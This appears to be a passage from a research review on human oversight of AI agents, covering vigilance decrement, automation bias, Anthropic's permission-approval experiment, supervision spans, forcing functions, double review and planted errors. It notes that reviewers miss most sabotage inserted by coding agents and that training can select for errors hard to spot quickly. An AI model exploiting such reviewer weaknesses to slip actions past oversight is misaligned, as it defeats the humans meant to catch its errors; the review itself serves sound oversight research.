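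The models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Wen and colleagues also compared models, not time limits, so we don't know how many of the errors a longer review would have caught. The mechanism is still a reason for caution about short reviews. If the people whose approval trains a model have only a few minutes for each answer, the training rewards any answer that passes a few minutes of checking, including answers with errors that take longer to find. Reviewers who later get the same few minutes would then face errors that training has selected for being hard to spot in that time.

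## Experiments on repeated approvals and supervising several systems

Unlike most participants in the time-pressure experiments, a reviewer at work may approve hundreds of harmless outputs before a dangerous one arrives, and may be doing another job at the same time. Psychologists studied both problems long before people supervised AI agents.

### Long watches and rare targets

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours, and to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit is based on it.

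A double jump lasts only a moment, though, while a permission request or a loan file stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for breast screening, where radiologists look at each image until they choose to move on. People who control how long they look can still miss things because there is so rarely anything to find. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer.

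In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare.

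Habit explains some of these misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who answer "nothing there" so often that the response speeds up, and who then sometimes give it before they have found a target that is present. Haste is not the whole problem, though, because forcing people to respond more slowly did not raise detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, along with having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

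More time alone therefore did little to help participants report rare targets in these tests, perhaps because they had come to demand more evidence before reporting something so unusual, and a delay doesn't change that. But the tests used quick visual searches, and extra time might help more when a reviewer has to read a document.

### Monitoring alongside other work

Many people who approve an AI's actions are also writing code, seeing patients or answering email. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how such extra work affects monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some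 participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes of monitoring as one of three jobs, people with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only job, people detected failures very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. A staffing plan that counts the minutes of review but has people fit them around other duties would not account for this difference.

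Practice doesn't seem to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Giving reviewers nothing else to do may not be enough either. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one dangerous medicine. The software gave correct alerts, no alerts, or wrong alerts that flagged a safe medicine and missed the dangerous one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and could check them against a drug reference.

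| Alerts | Dangerous medicine prescribed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% of cases | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Wrong alerts left patients worse off than no alerts, even though prescribing was the students' only job. This result may differ from the flight simulator result because the alerts were harder to check. Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias depends on how complex it is to verify that the automation is working, and here the students had to open a reference and relate it to the patient's history.

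They also tried to raise the workload by giving some patients eight prescriptions instead of three, with almost three times as much information, and by interrupting students in some cases to have them work out a dose. Neither change made automation bias worse. When the alerts were wrong, students missed 75% of the dangerous medicines on long lists and 79% on short ones. The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 25 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate effect of workload.

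A second analysis of the same experiment found, surprisingly, that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. The third analysis, Lyell and colleagues' *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), suggests why. Students who looked things up spent 34% of their time in the drug reference when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Those who checked less made more errors. The lower load may therefore have been a result of students no longer checking, and not the cause of their failure.

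When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the error even though they had opened the reference entry that would have revealed it. A record of a reviewer opening the right document is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer took in its contents.

### One dangerous command among many

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a separate AI classifier that blocks risky actions would replace most of these requests by default. The experiment behind the decision, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is far larger than the others in this section.

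A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.) The automated check judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

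| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. A person who reviews what an automated filter lets through may therefore contribute much less than their average performance suggests.

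Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed level. This looks like a vigilance decrement or a growing habit of clicking "approve". But each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised session length or the command's position. If the vendor planted the command after a fixed time, the testers who had already handled 50 requests would have been the fastest clickers, and some of the fall would reflect that difference between testers rather than the effect of repeated approvals.

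Even when they were fresh, most testers were not examining the requests, so the early 17% block rate matters more for staffing than the later decline. If testers had kept up that rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. With more breaks or shorter sessions, they might have blocked those extra 36, but more than 870 would still have gone through.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Automatic approval lets agents run for longer, and the company reports that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't give false alarm rates for the experiment, which matter because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how closely those commands matched what the classifier was built to stop.

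The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers whose files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% may therefore not reflect what developers do with their own projects, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these differences to explain easily.

Other research also suggests that many people barely check an AI's work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common failure was minimal review of the code, at 67%, while trust built up through routine use accounted for 11%.

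### What users approve in practice

Anthropic's usage data come from people doing their own work. Users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. The company infers that many people approve single requests by reflex.

The 97% can't establish that, since most requests are probably harmless. The 39% is also hard to read as a sign of careful checking. A user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and such a preference has nothing to do with danger. The contrast does show that people don't approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. (Whether fewer, larger approvals get better review is a matter for trials.)

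Users' settings are stronger evidence of impatience with repeated approvals. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 62% had turned on a bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Staff at an organisation that relies on such requests may already have disabled them.

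Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer to approve each step, so the comparison doesn't show that manual approval caused the difference. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives an earlier approval rate of 93%, cautions that the check is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

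### Faults that no test reveals

The programmers studied in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) usually checked the AI's work but still missed most of the hidden faults. A tester who approves a dangerous command, by contrast, may not have read it.

Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a blatant fault, which made an automatic test fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent fault, which the test didn't catch. Participants were told that passing the test did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They moved on when the test had passed and they were satisfied with the solution.

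Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the fault. They fixed 75% in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 8% in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

Participants' confidence did not indicate which solutions were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which the fault survived (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asks reviewers to mark the cases they feel unsure about would have had little warning of these errors.

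Dissanayake and colleagues identified where participants' checking failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required test. In 23 of these, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. In the billing task, for example, an approved charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. In five of the 35 tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

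The main difficulty was thinking of the right thing to test, and reviewers can fail at that even with plenty of time. Rarity can't explain these misses, because four tasks in six contained a fault. Participants also didn't have to get through a long run of approvals.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The first figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference exaggerates how much longer they spent looking. Participants also chose their own pace, and someone who already suspects a fault has a reason to keep looking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of the 43 surviving faults participants would have caught if they had been required to spend ten minutes on each.

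After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. Their success rate with silent faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to carry out an extra check, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the findings suggest that feedback on missed errors can improve review without making it longer.

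A visible failure may also make people briefly more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. It is consistent with the flight simulator experiment, where people stayed alert to a routine whose reliability kept changing.

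### How many systems one person can supervise

All of these reviewers dealt with one AI system at a time. The number of systems a person oversees at once is the span of supervision. It is similar to the "span of control", which management researchers use to mean the number of workers under one manager. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply span of control to AI. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate, and expect the answer to vary with the task.

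Robotics researchers have a simple formula for an upper limit, which they call fan-out. Let T_u be the time a robot can run unattended before it needs help, and T_a the attention it then needs:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_u}{T_a} + 1$$

If an AI agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most 20/5 + 1 = 5 such agents. While the first agent runs, the person can give the four others 5 minutes each and return to the first just as it stops. Five agents fill the whole 25-minute cycle, leaving no spare time for a difficult question, a phone call or two agents stopping at once.

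Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several unmanned aircraft, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait in a queue (W_q) because the operator is busy with another one, or wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help (W_s):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_u}{T_a + W_q + W_s} + 1$$

If each agent waits 2 minutes in the queue and another 3 before the person notices it, the limit falls from five agents to three.

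Queueing theory can also estimate the waits. Suppose that running times and attention times vary at random around 20 and 5 minutes, with the same exponential pattern as the review times in the earlier staffing examples, and that an agent stops until the person gets to it:

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait per request | Requests handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 2.4 |
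| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 6.6 |
| 4 | 69% | 4 minutes | 8.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 11.6 |

The backlog can't grow without limit here, because a waiting agent makes no new requests. Each added agent increases the number of handled requests by less than the one before. Going from five to eight agents, a 60% increase, raises handled requests by only about 21% and leaves the person almost no pause. Neglecting an agent that carries on unless somebody stops it is more dangerous, because a mistake may keep doing harm throughout the wait.

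Shorter reviews raise the number of agents the formula says one person can supervise, just as they shorten queues. If the person gives each agent 2 minutes instead of 5, the limit rises from five agents to eleven, but the formula doesn't account for whether 2 minutes are enough. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, reading 20 minutes of continuous output would take between 70 minutes and more than three hours. A developer who spends 5 minutes on it is reading only a sample, or relying on tests and the agent's own summary.

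Agents that can run for longer don't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. If each agent worked alone for 200 minutes and still needed only 5 minutes of attention, the limit would rise from five agents per person to 41. But if checking ten times as much work takes ten times as long, the limit stays at five.

Experience with drones suggests caution about having one person supervise many systems. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, cite research in which operators with demanding control tasks worked effectively with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three or more in complex settings. In a trial of their own search-and-rescue display, operators felt pressured to answer the many drone alerts and often missed important messages on another tab.

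The time left to intervene matters as well as the number of systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on remote supervision in which the time available was among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, often stronger than experience. It also describes a hypothetical military system that continuously reallocates tasks. The number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the system produces them, not on the number of officers, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest.

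### Developers with several coding agents

Long and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on people who supervise several software agents. Sixteen developers from the researchers' own company worked on two small applications, each with six tasks and a limit of 20 minutes. For one application, they used ordinary tools. For the other, they used a planning screen that showed which tasks depended on each other, a log of what each agent had done, and a dashboard that highlighted agents waiting for input.

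With the extra tools, developers ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak, compared with 2.31 without them. They finished 5.7 of the six tasks instead of 4.2, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. The number of agents they felt comfortable supervising rose from 2.6 to 4. In the fan-out formula, a dashboard shortens W_s because the person sees sooner that an agent has stopped.

However, developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review any code in either condition, so the experiment measured how much work people can keep going and can't show how many faults they would have missed with two agents or with four. A manager who used it to decide how many agents one person should supervise would be considering only output.

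The peaks of two to three agents are close to what developers report. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at one research organisation who regularly run agents in parallel. Eight typically had three sessions open. Each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight sessions at once, although one developer described giving small, isolated problems to 20.

A formula based on stops and interruptions leaves out supervision that happens before an agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan its work. Ten minutes spent on instructions may reduce the number of stops, so a team that counts only the time after each stop would underestimate the attention an agent needs.

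### Too little to do

In the example above, a person supervising one agent has nothing to do 80% of the time. Richard and colleagues summarise evidence that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor take in information more passively, notice failures later and need time to work out what has happened, and reducing their workload further would not solve this problem.

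People often do something else while they wait for an agent. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another would give the agent a task, do something else and come back only to look at the result. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually started a second or third agent because they were idle. One of them, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

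Adding agents reduces boredom but doesn't give the person a steady workload. By the same calculation as in the table, someone with five agents has nothing to do a fifth of the time and has at least two agents waiting 30% of the time. Someone who is busy 80% of the time on average can therefore have both periods when their attention drifts and periods when every extra minute spent on one agent delays several others.

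## Trials of ways to protect careful review

Reviewers who have enough time may still approve a case without checking it carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command even at the start of a session. Researchers have therefore tested measures that make people examine a case before they decide, or that bring in a second person. Most of these measures take time that reviewers also need for their caseload.

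### Slowing down a single decision

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 online participants. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one forcing design, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another,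 they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly because the AI was still processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw it at once or had no AI. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove:

| Design | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
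| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by nearly 5. Accuracy on the other meals must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that forcing designs make people rely less on the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

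This side effect matters more when errors are rare. If only one AI answer in a hundred were wrong and the two effects stayed the same size, people would spoil roughly 25 good answers for every extra error they caught. That could still be worthwhile if the error was a dangerous prescription, but hardly if it was a mistake in a routine refund.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether giving one's own answer first works better than simply waiting. They do take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 400 cases a day adds 3 hours and 20 minutes, unless reviewers use the wait to study the case. The two reviewers in the staffing examples share 28 four-minute cases an hour, which leaves them eight minutes to spare between them. Another half minute per case would take 14 minutes an hour, so their backlog would grow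 without limit.

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer can take as long as one working without AI, which removes much of the reason for having the AI. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzle, answering first added only 3 seconds per case without timers and 14 seconds with them. It would add more time for a loan file or a scan.

People who don't enjoy effortful thinking benefited less from the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score on a questionnaire about "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mentally demanding activities. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the increase could be chance. Both halves improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient,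 the easier part of the task.

The people who benefited most from the forcing designs also trusted and liked them less than the ordinary version. Participants overall rated the designs more complex but no more difficult. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who tend to abandon systems that demand it.

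In two newer experiments, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*) tested showing people only part of the AI's explanation, to make them think about the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This may be because a complete explanation of a route or a spelling correction is easy to check.

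Vasconcelos and colleagues describe forcing designs as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes. Making the check easier would also change that effort, and it would save time instead of using it.

The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Replacing the recommendation with a descriptive flag added no step to the decision, and people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

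There is less evidence for asking reviewers to give reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says earlier work showed that overreliance falls when people have to consider why the AI might be wrong. That work appears to be Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but none of its three designs asked people for reasons. Written reasons could give auditors something to check, but reviewers who handle hundreds of cases a day could end up pasting in the same sentence each time.

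### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors and a second, equally good one works independently, only 30% of 30% get past both, so together they catch 91%. The formula for two reviewers who each catch a share p is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

Reviewers are rarely that independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose nobody can spot a fifth of the errors, and each of two reviewers catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch 79%. Two people who have both seen the AI's wrong answer may miss the same errors, since it can mislead them in the same way.

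The second person may also change how hard the first one works. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on it. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people who shared responsibility for monitoring an automated system checked fewer of its decisions than people working alone. In one of these experiments, two people together checked no more decisions than one person alone. In another experiment, people proofread a document that somebody else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker was very reliable.

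Cymek then tested two ways of having people check one after the other. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second checker in a team of two. A coloured frame around the image put them under mild time pressure. In the first experiment, the second checker did not see what the first had marked:

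| | Alone | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Targets found | 40% | 71% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The checkers in this experiment did not loaf. The first checkers found 50% of the targets and the second found 46%. From those rates, the formula for independent reviewers predicts 73% for the team, close to the actual 71%.

In the second experiment, the second checker saw scripted marks that seemed to come from the first. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers, but not significantly less than the 7.6 of people working alone. After the marks stopped, second checkers found about as many targets as people working alone did, and the teams again found about two thirds of the targets.

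In an earlier experiment by Cymek, by contrast, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts did much less checking of their own, while those who didn't see the verdicts kept checking. Participants also had two other tasks to do, which may explain the different result, though the experiments differed in other ways too, and each group had only about 20 people. A reviewer who is also writing code or answering email may therefore be a poor second checker, especially when the screen shows that a colleague has approved.

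Cymek concludes that a second person is most useful when individuals miss far more than is acceptable, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and the checkers have no other task to do at the same time. Hiding the first verdict is also a sensible precaution, although the two letter-search experiments found no clear difference between teams.

Double reading takes roughly twice as much reviewer time. In the staffing example, it raises the work from 1.87 reviewers' worth to 3.73, so three reviewers can no longer keep up. Cymek's experiments do not show whether one person with 15 seconds per image would have done as well as two people with less than 8 seconds each. Wolfe's group found little benefit from making people search more slowly, which favours adding a second person, but an organisation with enough staff for double reading should test both.

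### Two readers only where the risk is high

Breast screening programmes in many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. Cymek cites mixed evidence on whether a second reader helps. Some studies found slightly more cancers with two readers, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. A large Swedish trial tested whether an AI system could decide which examinations need a second reader.

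*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

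Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, the cancer news service ecancer reported in January 2026. If ordinary screening takes two readings per examination, that leaves an average of 1.12, so roughly one examination in eight would have had a second reader. The 44% is a drop in the number of readings, and it doesn't show whether radiologists spent longer on each one.

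Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Suppose the group without AI had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 found later, before the next screening. If the groups were the same size, the percentages imply that the AI group had about 95 found at screening and 23 found later. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer turned up later. Some of the other 18 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that radiologists with AI can do about half the reading without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that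 they miss fewer dangerous ones.

The AI score probably worked because it directed the second reader to the examinations where cancer was most likely. A wrong low score did less damage than it would in a system that releases low-risk cases unread, because a specialist radiologist still looked at every examination with the help of the AI's marks. The trial changed the number of readers and introduced the marks at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

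Some of these conditions are unusual. The radiologists were examining images of patients, and the AI was a second source of information. A reviewer of AI-written text or code is checking the AI's own output, and a risk score from the same system may be low for the errors it can't recognise. Screening programmes also learn later which women had cancer, so they can check whether low scores are safe, but many organisations never find out which of their unreviewed decisions were wrong. The saving also came from a service that used two readers for everyone. An organisation with one reviewer per case has no second reading to remove, and copying the method would mean adding readings for its riskiest cases.

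### Planted cases

Airport security inserts fake weapons into some of screeners' X-ray images. This makes targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones, and it shows how many of the fakes each screener misses. The evidence for planting cases like this comes mainly from visual search, including Wolfe's experiments, where bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms.

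*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one would get a break, different work or more training. The paper does not test this proposal.

A few planted errors are not enough to estimate one reviewer's miss rate precisely. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere in the range 6–44%. With 20 missed out of 100, the range narrows to 13–29%. At four minutes a case, 100 planted cases take almost seven hours to review, and at one per working day they take about five months. Planted cases can therefore show how a team performs over a month, but not whether one reviewer is too tired to continue this afternoon.

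The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, extra time helped people reject planted errors but made no visible difference to how often they rejected the AI's genuine mistakes. A team that does well on planted errors could likewise miss real ones. Where an AI agent acts as soon as someone approves, the organisation has to make sure a planted command can't run.

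### Breaks, rotation and larger approvals

The case for breaks also rests on other studies of monitoring. In Lee and colleagues' air traffic task, pauses of 8 to 30 seconds seemed enough to stop errors from building up. In Cymek's first experiment, which lasted about an hour, people searching for letters sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image over the session without finding significantly fewer targets. In the second experiment, people who had no marks to guide them found fewer targets than average in the last quarter, but everyone saw the images in the same order, so the last ones may have been harder. None of these studies shows how often someone who reads legal drafts or agent logs should take a break.

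Breaks need staff to cover them. If reviewers take ten minutes off in every hour, utilisation for the three reviewers in the staffing example rises from 62% to 75%, and they can still keep up. With two reviewers, more work arrives each hour than they can do in the remaining fifty minutes, so the breaks would either lengthen the queue or shorten the reviews.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks along with rotation, either between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. They also suggest shifts, so that several people share oversight of a long-running task. Rotation may restore attention and preserve skill, but whoever takes over has to learn what has happened so far. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to do this. Rotation therefore suits moderators, whose cases are short and separate, better than people who supervise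 an agent through a long task.

Fewer, larger approvals interrupt reviewers less often. In what Mitchell and colleagues call batch review, an agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. The reviewer can see how the actions relate, and might notice that two harmless-looking steps are dangerous in combination. Instead of spending ten seconds on each of fifty approvals, a reviewer could spend the same total time, just over eight minutes, on one batch.

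The closest evidence is Anthropic's usage data, in which users rejected plans far more often than single requests, but this wasn't a trial. Larger approvals also carry risks, since one careless click can let through fifty actions, and reviewing finished work is too late to stop irreversible ones. Reviewing a plan beforehand avoids being too late, but the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A sensible compromise would be to batch reversible actions and approve irreversible ones separately, though this also needs a trial.

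### What the job is like

The measures so far rely on reviewers being willing to work carefully. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 experienced graders in psychology and computer science. The graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. Own-answer-first designs try to produce this behaviour, but the graders found it inefficient and frustrating. They still had to read and judge everything, so the AI saved them no work. They also felt responsible for errors they had no time to find.

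After discussing this, participants preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some would have chosen the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which would leave the hard ones unexamined. In the paper prototypes drawn afterwards, two groups left out the accept button for individual tests because it would tempt people to grade each one again. Other prototypes reminded people to take breaks or to finish after a set time. The workshops did not measure whether any design caught more errors.

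Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and the tutors could skip most of them.

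The tutors found the amount of work manageable but called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, which a smaller caseload would not have solved.

In week nine, the researchers added several features to the review screen and revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback. Tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. Afterwards, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher. They were still unsure whether their feedback mattered, because the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once.

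The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had given opposite verdicts on similar conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't settle this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error. More thinking time won't settle it either. Without an agreed standard, a team also can't score planted cases.

The study included only eight people, who used the new screen for about three weeks, so it can describe the problems of one job but can't estimate effects. It did not count missed errors. The popular filter might even increase missed errors, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and dull ones can contain errors too. A team could avoid this by letting reviewers choose part of their caseload and assigning the rest at random.

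### Combining measures

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to people who use AI a lot. They also warn that a company may train its agents on approvals from tired reviewers, and so reward confident, easily skimmed output that makes the next review worse. They don't expect any single measure to prevent this and want organisations to combine several.

Besides own-answer-first designs, planted errors and breaks, Mitchell and colleagues list regular practice without AI, an end to output targets, and a rule that nobody who benefits from an approval may give it. They would also monitor reviewers for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy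 the measure. For example, a reviewer whose manager wants longer reviews can leave a case open without working on it.

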